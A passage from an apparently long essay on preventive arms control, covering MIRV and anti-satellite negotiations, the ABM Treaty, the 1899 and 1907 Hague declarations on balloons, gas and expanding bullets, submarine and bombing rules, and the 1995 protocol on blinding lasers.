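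In May 1972, Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed an agreement on offensive weapons that froze the number of missile launchers for five years but did not limit warheads. Kissinger's office estimated that MIRVs would increase the number of warheads on Minuteman missiles from 1,100 to 2,100 without new silos. The Soviet Union began deploying its own MIRVs in 1974 and was soon adding about 500 warheads a year to its land-based missiles. Between 1970 and 1980, the number of American strategic warheads more than doubled, and the Soviet number more than tripled.

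### Whether the chance was real

Kieninger calls the first months of Nixon's presidency a unique opportunity. The two countries were close to parity, and Soviet negotiators wanted strict limits on missile defences, which would have removed the main official reason for American MIRVs. In October 1969, the House committee found no firm evidence that either side had passed the point of no return. Several officials saw at the time that a MIRV ban was also in the American interest. Spiers pointed out that the SS-9 could carry seven times the payload of a Minuteman, so the United States would move ahead quickly in the early 1970s and then lose much of the benefit.

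But Nixon did not want a ban. He told his military chiefs in 1971 that "we are not gonna freeze ourselves", and Kieninger presents strong evidence that Nixon and Kissinger worked to prevent one. They expected American technology to restore some of the country's lost superiority. They kept MIRVs after the 1972 treaty had restricted the defences that MIRVs were supposed to penetrate, so those defences were probably never the only reason for the programme.

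Moscow's aims are harder to determine. Soviet leaders rejected an American offer to freeze strategic weapons in 1964, when they were far behind, and Kosygin avoided the subject when he met Johnson in 1967. Their own proposal in 1970 exempted exactly the tests they still needed. They may have wanted their own MIRVs, or they may have been willing to accept a ban only if it didn't leave the Americans permanently ahead. An American offer to ban flight tests without requiring inspections would have helped to show which was true, but Washington never made one, as McCloy's committee complained. Kieninger concedes that the Soviet response to Smith's freeze remains unknown.

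The claim that neither government wanted a ban is therefore well supported for Washington but unproven for Moscow. In early 1968, a test ban could have treated both countries equally. By the summer of 1970, the Americans had finished their main tests, and Kieninger thinks the Soviet Union would no longer accept a test ban alone. Starting talks earlier would have removed this obstacle, but not Nixon's wish to stay ahead.

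By 1973 Kissinger wanted limits on MIRVs because the Soviet Union was about to have them. He proposed that the Soviets stop testing MIRVs on land-based missiles while the United States kept those it had already deployed. In private he called the American position "so cynical that I'm embarrassed to put it forward", and Brezhnev flatly rejected it. In November 1974 the two countries agreed on a ceiling of 1,320 MIRVed missiles each, far more than either had at the time. To make these missiles countable, they agreed in the SALT II treaty of 1979 to treat every missile of a type tested with MIRVs as if it carried them.

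Getting rid of MIRVs took much longer. The START II treaty of 1993 would have banned them on land-based missiles, but it never came into force. Peterson (2016) reports in *The Second Coming of MIRVs* that under President Obama, the United States went back to one warhead on each Minuteman to reduce the incentive to strike first. It could do this on its own partly because its submarines still carried MIRVs. Meanwhile, China was putting multiple warheads on its DF-5B missile.

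### The ABM Treaty and systems nobody had built

The ABM Treaty shows that the same two governments, in the same talks, could restrict a weapon already being deployed. The Soviet Union had almost finished a system of 64 launchers around Moscow when Spiers wrote in March 1970. The treaty, signed in May 1972, banned defence of the whole country but let each side defend two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site.

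The difference arose partly because missile defence had weak support in Washington. Nixon's Safeguard system survived a Senate vote in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie, and Kissinger's office admitted in 1972 that the full system could not have got through Congress "under any circumstances". Nixon therefore gave up little by signing the treaty, which stopped the Soviet Union from expanding a system that worried American planners. A ban on missile defence was also easier to check, because a national defence needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. Neither side had to look inside the other's equipment.

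The treaty was also preventive. It banned developing, testing or deploying defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers, almost none of which existed. An agreed statement required further discussion and an amendment before either side could deploy fixed land-based systems that used new physical principles, such as lasers, in place of interceptor missiles.

These provisions came under strain after President Reagan launched the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence research programme, in 1983. In 1985 his administration argued that the treaty allowed the testing of space-based systems if they relied on new physical principles. Senator Sam Nunn studied the negotiating record and disagreed, and Congress refused to fund tests that the older interpretation forbade. The treaty's wording on technologies not yet built allowed this dispute, but the limits survived.

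President George W. Bush gave six months' notice of withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in December 2001, citing the threat of attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, ending any remaining hope for that treaty's ban on land-based MIRVs. In January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of interceptors in space, which the ABM Treaty would have prohibited. The ABM Treaty's ban on systems not yet built lasted thirty years, but it depended on the same political support as the rest of the treaty.

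### Anti-satellite weapons and the talks of 1978–79

Both 1972 agreements forbade interference with the satellites each side used to check compliance, but did not ban weapons that could destroy those satellites. The Outer Space Treaty banned such weapons only if they were weapons of mass destruction placed in orbit.

The Soviet Union first tested its satellite interceptor successfully in 1968. After a rocket put it into an orbit close to its target's, the interceptor approached and exploded, hitting the target with fragments. The tests stopped after 1971 and resumed in 1976. The United States had kept a few nuclear-armed missiles on Johnston Island in the Pacific for use against satellites, but retired them in 1975, partly because a nuclear explosion in space would damage its own satellites too. The positions in the MIRV talks were now reversed, since the Soviet Union had the tested weapon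 and the Americans were behind but expected to overtake it.

President Carter sought a ban on anti-satellite weapons while developing a new one, a small missile that an F-15 fighter would carry to high altitude and fire at a satellite. He hoped the missile would give Moscow a reason to negotiate and would be available if the talks failed. But developing it also gave the US Air Force a programme to protect during the talks.

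The delegations met in Helsinki in June 1978, in Bern in January 1979 and in Vienna from April to June. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on the American space shuttle, which was designed to approach satellites and bring them back to Earth. The Americans would not restrict the shuttle, a largely civilian vehicle on which their space programme depended. The two sides also disagreed about which satellites to protect. Moscow did not want to promise safety to the satellites of third countries, or to any it considered to be acting against the Soviet Union.

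U.S. officials disagreed about how much to ban. A ban on owning anti-satellite weapons would have required checking that the Soviet Union had destroyed its interceptors, which were small and flew on an ordinary rocket. Banning only tests would have left the Soviet Union with a tested weapon and stopped the American one before its first flight. Some officials preferred a simple promise not to attack satellites. The delegations planned to meet again, but the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended the talks. The Reagan administration did not resume them, and told Congress in 1984 that it had found no further agreement worth having, largely because of verification.

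The case for a missed opportunity is weaker for anti-satellite weapons than for MIRVs. Both governments negotiated, and neither made an offer obviously designed to fail, but neither was willing to give up much. The Soviet Union would not accept a ban that did not cover the shuttle, and the Pentagon did not want to give up its new missile before it had flown. Talks before 1968 would have avoided the problem that the Soviet interceptor had already been tested, but they could not have settled what counts as an anti-satellite weapon, since almost any manoeuvrable spacecraft can ram another.

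### Testing pauses and the pledge of 2022

A few years later, the Soviet Union and the United States limited their anti-satellite tests without a treaty. The Soviet Union last tested its interceptor in June 1982. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons into space as long as other countries held back. The United States still destroyed one of its own satellites with the F-15 missile in September 1985. Against the president's wishes, Congress then cut off money for further tests against objects in space unless the Soviet Union resumed its own, and the Air Force cancelled the programme in 1988.

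No country destroyed a satellite in a test for the next 21 years. China ended the pause in January 2007 by hitting an old weather satellite with a ground-launched missile, creating more than 3,000 pieces of debris large enough to track. In 2008, the United States shot down its own failing satellite, saying it wanted to prevent the fuel on board from hurting anyone. It used a modified missile-defence interceptor, which showed that any country with such interceptors may also have an anti-satellite weapon. India destroyed a satellite in 2019, and Russia destroyed one in November 2021. Debris from the Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russians, to take shelter.

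In April 2022 the United States promised not to carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the Earth to their target without entering orbit first. Within two years at least 37 countries had made this promise, including Canada, Japan, Britain, South Korea, Australia and every member of the European Union. In December 2022 the United Nations General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. These three are the only countries besides the United States that had destroyed satellites with such missiles, and none of them had made the promise.

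The pledge is a political declaration, so a later president can drop it. It is also narrow, since it allows states to keep the missiles, to test them against an empty point in space, and to use lasers, jammers or interceptors in orbit. But its narrowness makes it easy to verify, because a shattered satellite leaves debris that many countries can track. The narrowness also makes the pledge simple enough for states to coordinate around.

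The United States gave up little, since it had already shown in 1985 and 2008 that it could hit a satellite. Its 1970 offer to stop MIRV tests was similar, because its own were nearly complete, and countries still developing anti-satellite missiles might object for the same reason. Russia and China have also tested successfully and would lose little too, so this does not explain why they refused. They more likely refused because they want something broader in return. Since 2008 they have promoted a draft treaty against placing weapons in space, which would restrict American space-based missile defences but not their own ground-launched missiles. Successive American governments have rejected it for that reason and because it has no means of verification.

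## Rules written before the weapon was understood: gas, aircraft and submarines

Negotiators who act before anyone has tested a weapon avoid the problem that hampered the MIRV talks, but they have to guess how the weapon will work. Delegates made several such guesses at the 1899 Hague peace conference, which Tsar Nicholas II of Russia had called. His motives were partly financial. According to *Against the laws of humanity* (Chas, 2026), Germany and Austria-Hungary had bought quick-firing artillery that Russia could hardly afford to match. The conference put off any limit on military budgets and rejected limits on high explosives and new field guns, but it adopted three declarations, on gas shells, expanding bullets and projectiles dropped from balloons. Each declaration bound its parties only in wars among themselves, and stopped applying if a state outside it joined either side.

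### The five-year ban on attack from balloons

The first of the three, *Declaration (IV,1)*, banned attacks from balloons or by "other new methods of a similar nature" for five years. That phrase was broad enough to include aeroplanes, four years before the first one flew.

A subcommittee had originally voted almost unanimously to make the ban permanent. *The Two Hague Conferences*, a 1908 history, describes how Captain William Crozier of the United States persuaded the delegates to limit it to five years. Crozier said that the balloons of the day could not be steered and that their few bombs would fall on soldiers and civilians alike, so he accepted a temporary ban. But he thought better aircraft might strike at the decisive point of a battle, shortening the fighting and sparing people elsewhere. He asked the delegates to "confine our action within the limits of our knowledge". Russia tried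 to get a ten-year ban instead and failed.

This was a correctable decision of the kind Collingridge later recommended. However, by the time governments knew more about aircraft, some had aircraft they wanted to keep. The ban expired in September 1905, according to the entry for the *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives* in Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database. When a second conference met in 1907, the French prime minister and war minister had just flown around Paris for two hours in a steerable airship and had decided to station airships at the forts on the German frontier.

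Belgium proposed renewing the ban for five years, and Britain proposed extending it to the end of a third peace conference. The British version passed by 29 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions, but France, Germany and Russia voted against it. Japan abstained, saying it saw little use in binding itself towards some powers while it had to keep up with the others. Britain ratified the *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1907) in November 1909. The third conference never met, so the ban never expired, but it did not apply to the First World War because the main continental powers had not joined the declaration.

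### Expanding bullets

The declaration on bullets dealt with a weapon already in use. British troops in India and Sudan had fired dum-dum bullets. Their hard metal jacket left the soft lead tip bare, so the bullet spread when it hit someone. The declaration banned "bullets which expand or flatten easily in the human body", such as those whose jacket does not fully cover the core or has cuts in it.

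The evidence behind the ban on dum-dum bullets was poor. According to Chas, much of it came from a German surgeon, Paul von Bruns, who had fired bullets into animal carcasses. British critics objected that he had used soft-nosed hunting bullets rather than dum-dums. One of them, the surgeon Alexander Ogston, argued that a bullet's speed and weight caused most of the damage, so fully jacketed bullets could wound just as badly. The British delegate, Sir John Ardagh, shocked the other delegates by saying his soldiers needed dum-dums to stop the charge of "savage races". Only Britain and the United States voted against the ban.

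The ban nevertheless lasted. Britain went back to ordinary bullets for the Boer War and joined the declaration in 1907. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, know of no proven violation in more than a century. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2012), in *Expanding Bullets (Rule 77)*, treat the ban as customary law in both international and civil wars. But Coupland and Loye point out that obeying the strict wording does not always prevent the very large wounds the drafters had in mind. The declaration allows fully jacketed bullets that tumble inside the body and tear a large wound.

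The ban probably succeeded in part because most of its supporters gave up nothing by agreeing to it. Few armies besides the British used expanding bullets, and Britain had dropped its plans to use them in combat by the time it joined.

### The gas declaration and the cylinders at Ypres

In the *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, states promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Russia had first wanted to ban new explosives. When that failed, its naval delegate, Captain Scheine, proposed banning shells that spread harmful gas. An Austro-Hungarian delegate objected that all explosives give off some harmful gas, so Scheine limited the ban to shells made solely to spread it. The limit kept ordinary explosive shells legal, but the declaration did not cover gas released without a projectile.

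Captain Alfred Mahan, the American naval delegate, cast the subcommittee's only vote against the ban on gas shells. *The Two Hague Conferences* reports that he argued nobody had a working gas shell or had tested one adequately, so the delegates could not know whether it would be crueller than the weapons they allowed. He added that people had once called firearms and torpedoes cruel too, and that it was illogical to forbid suffocating men with gas while allowing navies to sink ships and drown the crews.

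France used tear gas grenades in August 1914, with little effect. In October Germany fired 3,000 shells containing a chemical irritant at British troops near Neuve-Chapelle, and in January 1915 it fired 18,000 tear gas shells at the Russians at Bolimów, where the cold stopped the gas from spreading. On 22 April 1915, near Ypres, German soldiers opened 5,730 cylinders by hand and let the wind carry about 170 tons of chlorine into the French lines. Scharre and Lamberth put the number of French soldiers killed or injured at 6,000. When Britain and France protested, Germany replied that the declaration covered only projectiles.

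That was correct about the cylinders, but it does not explain why Germany used gas. Its army had already fired gas shells twice, although a lawyer could have argued that gas was not the "sole object" of the shells at Neuve-Chapelle because they also contained shrapnel. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases, 1899* notes that the Hague Regulations of 1899 and 1907 also prohibited poison in general. Germany had military reasons to use gas, and the loophole gave it an excuse. Both sides were looking for a way to break the stalemate in the trenches, and Germany feared that France would find one first, partly because of false newspaper reports about a French gas shell.

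Britain released chlorine from cylinders at Loos a few months later, and some of it blew back over British troops. Both sides then turned to gas shells despite the declaration, and had fired 66 million by the end of the war. Gas killed about 90,000 people, less than 1 per cent of the war's dead, and had little effect on the outcome.

### Why the main powers held back in the Second World War

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases", regardless of how they were delivered. This closed the loophole Germany had used at Ypres. But Britain, France, the Soviet Union and others declared that they would no longer be bound if an enemy used gas first, and they kept stocks of gas so that they could retaliate.

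By the Second World War, Britain, the United States, Germany and the Soviet Union each had tens of thousands of tons of mustard gas, yet they hardly used it on the battlefield. The law cannot fully explain this restraint, because the United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975. Moral revulsion cannot fully explain it either, at least in Germany, which murdered huge numbers of people with gas in the Holocaust.

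Reciprocity explains more, because a state considering using gas first has to weigh what it would gain before the enemy replies against what it would suffer afterwards. In 1915 German commanders could hope that a surprise attack would break the front before the enemy had gas of its own. By 1940 both sides had masks, stocks of gas and the experience of the previous war, so neither expected gas to decide a campaign. The first user would gain little, and then both armies would have to fight in masks while their cities were exposed to gas bombs. Germany had developed nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but the Allies could still have replied with mustard gas.

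Restraint often failed when the victim could not retaliate in kind. Italy used gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol, and Japan used it in China, which had no chemical weapons. A state close to defeat might also have decided it had nothing left to lose by using gas. Britain planned to use it if Germany invaded, and the United States considered using it in an invasion of Japan.

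The rule's simplicity also helped. Schelling pointed out that a rule allowing "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom, which enemies could hardly settle during a war. Scharre and Lamberth add that governments could keep their gas in central stores, so a junior officer was unlikely to start a gas war by accident.

### Aircraft: a permitted weapon with forbidden targets

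The 1907 conference also prohibited bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means", which included bombing from the air. In August 1914 a German airship bombed Liège in Belgium and killed nine civilians. By then the first balloon ban had expired and Germany had voted against the second, so only the rule on undefended towns remained, though Scharre and Lamberth write that such attacks came despite the Hague prohibitions. Germany later carried out 51 airship raids and 27 aeroplane raids on Britain, killing about 1,400 people.

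In 1923 a commission of jurists drafted a fuller set of rules for air war. The rules forbade bombing "for the purpose of terrorizing the civilian population" and allowed attacks only on military targets. Aircraft could not attack even those targets if doing so meant bombing civilians indiscriminately. Near the front, however, they could bomb a town if the troops there seemed important enough to justify the danger to civilians. No government adopted the rules, but in 1938 the League of Nations endorsed similar principles. When war broke out in September 1939, Britain, France and Germany all accepted President Roosevelt's appeal not to bomb civilians or unfortified cities.

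Ports, railway yards and factories are mostly in or near cities, and bombers could not hit them reliably. In 1941 the Butt Report, a British government study, found that only about one in three crews who believed they had attacked their target had come within five miles of it. Crozier had expected that an aircraft its crew could steer would also be accurate. Forty years later, bombers could carry tons of explosives hundreds of miles, but many of their bombs still hit people who were not the intended targets.

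Germany bombed Warsaw at once, arguing that the city had defences and so was not covered by the rule of 1907. Poland could do little in return. Hitler was more careful with Britain, which could retaliate, and at first prohibited air attacks even on British warships unless Britain attacked first. In May 1940 German bombers killed about 1,000 people in Rotterdam, though Allied newspapers reported 30,000 deaths. Britain then began bombing industrial targets in Germany, and its crews often hit the surrounding houses. In August Hitler was still ordering his air force to attack only military targets, and he alone was to decide on any "terror attacks" in reprisal.

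On the night of 24 August several German bombers lost their way and bombed central London. Britain answered by bombing Berlin, and Hitler then promised to destroy British cities. Each side had held back as long as the other did, but now each retaliated, because neither government could tell an accident from a decision. With gas this mistake would have been much less likely, since an air force that drops gas almost certainly has orders to do so.

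### Submarines: rules that the crews could not follow

Russia proposed banning submarines in 1899, but the other delegates were divided and voted the idea down. Many thought submarines would only defend coasts and would mainly help countries that could not afford a large navy. The 1907 conference then wrote rules for war at sea without mentioning submarines.

Under the traditional law, a warship could attack an enemy warship without warning, but it had to stop a merchant ship and search it for forbidden cargo. Before sinking the ship, it had to get the crew to safety. A cruiser could do all this, but a submarine was safe only while hidden. Once it surfaced to give a warning, the merchant ship could ram it or shoot at it. The submarine also had no room for the people it was supposed to rescue.

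German submarines mostly followed these rules in the first months of the First World War. But Britain had begun arming merchant ships in 1913, supposedly for defence only, and secretly told their captains that they could treat any approaching submarine as hostile. In February 1915 Germany declared a war zone around the British Isles in response to the British blockade. The United States proposed that both sides use submarines against merchant ships only to stop and search them. Germany agreed and Britain refused, partly because it doubted that submarines could comply. Germany sank the liner *Lusitania* that May. It limited its attacks for a time after American protests, but in 1917 it began sinking merchant ships without restriction.

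By the time governments met again, they understood the problem. Britain proposed abolishing submarines at the Washington conference of 1921–22, but France and others blamed the way Germany had used them rather than the weapon itself. Governments could not agree on a ban, but they did not want to give up protecting merchant crews. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 and a separate protocol in 1936 therefore required submarines to follow the old rules for surface ships, even though submarines had already failed to follow them in the war.

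On 3 September 1939 Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules. Britain armed its merchant ships again, and even an unarmed ship could now report a submarine's position by radio, which in effect made it a scout for the Royal Navy. Within weeks Germany allowed attacks without warning on ships that used their radios when stopped or sailed without lights near Britain. In December 1941 the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

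### Whether better wording would have helped

Scharre and Lamberth advise writing early rules around a weapon's intended effect rather than its technical details, partly because of this history. They also conclude that a complete ban lasts better than a rule that allows the weapon in some circumstances. For gas, a complete ban means a ban on all use, not on possession.

| Rule | What it restricted | Main basis of the rule | What happened |
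|---|---|---|---|
| St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | Exploding or inflammable projectiles under 400 grams | Technical detail | Armies ignore the weight limit but rarely use bullets meant to explode in the body |
| Balloon declarations, 1899 and 1907 | All bombing from the air | Method of attack | The first expired and the main continental powers rejected the second |
| Hague Regulations, 1899 and 1907 | Poison | Effect | Did not prevent gas warfare |
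| Gas declaration, 1899 | Shells made only to spread gas | Technical detail and purpose | Germany went round it, then both sides ignored it |
| Bullet declaration, 1899 | Bullets that expand easily | Effect and technical detail | Widely kept |
| Geneva Protocol, 1925 | All use of poison gas in war | Effect | Mostly kept between the main powers, broken against weaker enemies |
| Draft air rules, 1923 | Bombing of civilians | Target | Never adopted, and similar promises collapsed in 1940 |
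| Submarine rules, 1930 and 1936 | Sinking merchant ships without warning or rescue | Target and procedure | All sides broke them |

These cases give mixed support to the lesson about intended effect. The St Petersburg Declaration fits it well, since armies now fire tracer rounds and small grenades that break the letter of the rule but still respect its purpose. The word "projectiles" plainly weakened the gas declaration, but the phrase "sole object", which was about intent, also left room for argument. The general rule against poison had no such gap and still failed to stop gas warfare. The ban on expanding bullets has lasted for more than a century, although Coupland and Loye classify it as a rule based on technical specifications.

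A rule about intent can also be easier to evade, because a government can deny the intent. Chas reports that the United States, which never joined the bullet declaration, considers expanding bullets illegal only if they were designed to cause unnecessary injury. This lets American forces use them on some missions, which the declaration's wording would forbid. Basing a rule on a weapon's effect probably keeps the rule relevant as technology changes, but there is less evidence that it makes states obey.

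The case for complete bans is stronger. In the Second World War, Britain and Germany had a simple rule on gas and a complicated understanding about bombing, and only the rule on gas held. But governments also expected more from bombing. Britain had built much of its air force around long-range bombers and believed that bombing could break German morale, whereas nobody in 1940 had comparable hopes for gas.

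Scharre and Lamberth suggest that complete bans on military aircraft and submarines might have worked where limits on their use did not, but there is little historical evidence that states would have accepted such bans. The balloon declaration completely banned bombing from the air, and the states with the best airships would not renew it. Britain proposed a complete ban on submarines, but other states did not agree. States agree to give up a weapon entirely mostly when they expect to manage without it, which partly explains why complete bans succeed.

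### Altmann's procedure, applied to gas

Governments could try to predict a weapon's effects more carefully before they write a rule. Altmann proposes doing so in four steps:

1. Scientists work out what the technology could do, how its effects would spread and what they would do to a target.
2. Analysts ask how armed forces would probably use it, against which targets, in what unusual ways and with what harm to bystanders.
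3. They look for dangerous consequences, such as breaches of existing law, an arms race, a less stable military balance, spread to other countries or harm to society and the environment.
4. If they find at least one, they design possible limits, decide how far to include civilian uses and work out how to check compliance.

If the delegates of 1899 had applied this procedure to gas, a chemist could have told them in the first step that chlorine damages the lungs, that it stays near the ground because it is heavier than air, and that factories already sold it in steel cylinders. The chemist could also have explained that a shell holds little gas. If each shell held 3 kilograms, an army would need roughly 57,000 shells to release the 170 tons that Germany used at Ypres.

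The second step would then have raised the question of how else an army might deliver so much gas. A Dutch general at the conference had already imagined dropping it from balloons. During the Crimean War, the British admiral Thomas Cochrane had proposed using sulphur fumes carried on the wind to drive the Russians out of Sevastopol, although his government kept the plan secret. Someone asked to list unusual ways of using gas could reasonably have thought of releasing it upwind of the enemy.

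In the third step, the analysts would have identified that gas conflicted with the rule against poison and endangered civilians, who had no masks. In the fourth, they would have had to leave chlorine production unrestricted, because industry needed chlorine for bleach. They would probably have recommended a ban on using poisonous gas by any means, close to the one in the Geneva Protocol 26 years later. Soldiers on the battlefield would have been able to see whether the enemy complied.

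The procedure would therefore probably have caught the drafting error. People using it would have been much less likely to predict the trench stalemate that made gas so tempting, or how well masks would work against it. A better text might not have stopped Germany either, since it had fired gas shells despite the existing one. Altmann (2020), in *Technology, Arms Control and World Order*, acknowledges that preventive limits have not slowed the general advance of military technology, probably because states that feel threatened care more about their own strength.

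## Early bans that held, and whether timing was the reason

Several later bans on weapons that armies had barely begun to field have lasted much better than the gas declaration of 1899. They include the 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which is the best known, and treaties on Antarctica, outer space, the seabed and environmental modification. Acting early may not be the reason they lasted. States may never have much wanted these weapons, in which case they might have kept the bans just as well if they had agreed to them later.

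### The campaign against blinding lasers

The eye focuses a laser beam onto the retina, so a beam far too weak to damage a vehicle can blind a person. By the 1980s armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and these lasers could blind people by accident. Several countries were also developing lasers to attack an enemy's sights and sensors, and in some cases the eyes of the people using them.

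Sweden first proposed a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. In 1980 states concluded the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty whose members decide by consensus and add protocols on particular weapons. A few states raised lasers during those talks but gave up for lack of support, according to a document in the casebook of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Sweden and Switzerland tried again at a Red Cross conference in 1986. Doswald-Beck (1996) writes in *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* that a few states interested in the weapons opposed the two countries, and most others thought such weapons were science fiction.

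The ICRC, where Doswald-Beck was one of the lawyers, held four meetings of experts between 1989 and 1991. At the first, the experts considered whether anyone was likely to manufacture laser weapons and whether the weapons would really blind people. At the second, they studied how lasers damage the eye. At the third, they compared blindness with other war injuries, because opponents of a ban argued that it was better to be blind than dead. At the fourth, officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law already prohibited blinding soldiers with lasers, but most of those present wanted a new CCW protocol.

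Many governments remained unconvinced. Officials readily accepted rules to protect civilians, but some doubted that the law could limit how soldiers injured each other in combat. In 1994 the ICRC published a short brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War.

The campaign got its chance at the CCW's first review conference, which governments had called to deal with landmines. Only Sweden's persistence kept the agenda open to lasers. At the last preparatory meeting, in January 1995, 25 countries supported a protocol on lasers and the United States alone opposed it.

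### Why the United States changed its mind

That spring Norinco, a Chinese arms company, offered a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its leaflet listed injuring the eyes of enemy soldiers among the main uses. The US Army was about to buy the Laser Countermeasure System (LCMS), which was mounted on an M16 rifle and officially meant to disrupt enemy optical equipment. The Army planned to buy about 2,500 of them at up to $100,000 each. Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) reports that the Army acknowledged the LCMS could burn out a human retina from 3,000 feet. Doswald-Beck thinks these two products helped the campaign, because governments could no longer believe the problem was decades away.

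Human Rights Watch, which was campaigning for a ban, published details of ten American laser programmes in May 1995. By the end of July, 51 members of Congress had signed a letter asking the Pentagon to support a protocol. American military lawyers had previously concluded that blinding soldiers with lasers was legal, but on 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, prohibited "lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and backed negotiations.

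The Army had awarded a contract for 50 LCMS prototypes the day before. Human Rights Watch suspected that the new policy was worded to protect the weapon, and The Roanoke Times reported that the Army considered its plans unaffected. But on 5 October, while delegates in Vienna were finishing the protocol, the Pentagon ordered the Army to stop the program. The Army had spent $23 million on the LCMS and was due to spend $17 million more, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Laser-Gun That Blinds Ruled Out*.

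Timing made this decision easier. No unit relied on the LCMS, so the Pentagon lost very little by cancelling it. But the weapon also had weak support. By some estimates the United States had spent over $400 million on lasers of this kind without fully fielding any. Human Rights Watch concluded from interviews with people working on the programmes that their military usefulness was "very limited". In a large war, long-range guided weapons would do most of the same tasks better, and in a small one the enemy would have few optical devices to attack. Human Rights Watch was seeking a ban and so had a reason to reach that conclusion, but the Army's long failure to field such a weapon supports it.

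American soldiers also stood to gain from a ban. Human Rights Watch (1998) quotes a 1996 US intelligence report that described Russia as the world leader in blinding lasers and raised the possibility that the weapons would spread widely. A cheap laser in the hands of guerrillas would have threatened American pilots more than the LCMS would have helped American infantry.

### What the protocol forbids and what it allows

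States adopted the protocol on blinding laser weapons on 13 October 1995. Article 1 prohibits the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, whether "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". Delegations had disagreed about the word "specifically". The American delegation said it covered weapons for which blinding was just one purpose, France took it to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC persuaded them to settle the dispute by adding the phrase about combat functions, which follows the American interpretation.

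The ban protects "unenhanced vision", which means the naked eye or an eye behind glasses or contact lenses. Article 1 also forbids states to transfer the weapons to anyone. Ten states wanted to ban production as well, but four objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate. States can therefore legally develop, make and store the weapons but not use them.

Under Article 2, states must take "all feasible precautions" to avoid permanently blinding people with other lasers, including by training their troops. An earlier draft would have prohibited individual soldiers from blinding people this way, and Britain and the United States feared war crimes charges against soldiers who blinded someone with a rangefinder. Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of the legitimate military use of lasers, including against optical equipment.

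Article 3's exemption for lasers used against optical equipment is the biggest ambiguity in the protocol on blinding lasers. A laser that burns out a camera may incidentally blind a person nearby. But binoculars have no electronics to destroy, and they concentrate the beam on the user's eye. Doswald-Beck argues that blinding someone this way is deliberate, so the exemption cannot cover it. A government could still read the wording differently, citing the words "unenhanced vision" in Article 1.

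Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to visual acuity below 20/200. A person with 20/200 vision must be 20 feet away to see what most people can see from 200. An eye specialist told the delegates that this scale was suited to the blurred vision caused by cataracts, not to laser injuries that destroy patches of the retina. The delegates kept it because no other measure was internationally recognized.

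Many military lasers therefore remain legal, including those that guide bombs, temporarily dazzle people or destroy equipment. *Army Says Border Laser Cut Drone Activity 75%* (Ryan, 2026) reports that an Army laser on the southern US border has destroyed 11 aircraft.

### Whether states have complied

The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons entered into force on 30 July 1998. vLex's *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* counts at least 109 states that have joined, including the United States, Russia and China. Nobody has shown that any army has since tried to blind soldiers permanently with lasers. Scharre and Lamberth consider the ban a success and write that no military has fielded blinding lasers.

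That may be too generous, because Human Rights Watch found in 1998 that the Pentagon had cancelled several blinding lasers but seemed to be modifying others into dazzlers. A laser that dazzles at one distance will blind permanently at a shorter one, so the difference between the two weapons depends partly on how soldiers use them. In 2003 a laser illuminated two American helicopters near the border between North and South Korea. The National Interest's *China's Laser Guns* reports that intelligence officials suspected the laser was Norinco's device, which the military calls the ZM-87 and which North Korea was thought to have bought.

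In December 2015 the Chinese military's newspaper reported that China had been updating its "blinding laser weapons". The Washington Free Beacon's *Chinese Military Using Blinding Laser Weapons* reported an American official's concern that this broke the protocol. Popular Science's *Chinese Soldiers Have Laser Guns* pointed out that using the weapons against cameras and thermal imagers would be legal. Both could be right, since the protocol's ban depends on what a weapon is designed to do, and the protocol includes no right to inspect weapons.

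The ban on blinding lasers was also not quite as early as its supporters say. It came before armies had adopted these weapons but after some had tried them. In a press release reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *Blinding Lasers Ban Enters Into Force* (1998), the ICRC called it the first time since 1868 that states had outlawed a weapon before it reached the battlefield. This overlooks the 1899 ban on gas shells. Britain had also put dazzling lasers on warships in the early 1980s, and the United States had sent two types of laser weapon to the Gulf War without using them. American military intelligence thought it "highly probable" that lasers had injured eyes in the Iran-Iraq War.

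### Antarctica, space, the seabed and the weather

Four Cold War treaties came at an earlier stage of weapons development than the laser protocol. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests on the continent. Its twelve signatories gave up the chance to fortify a place far from any likely war. Seven of them claimed territory there, and some of the claims overlapped, so the treaty also spared them a contest that the land was not worth.

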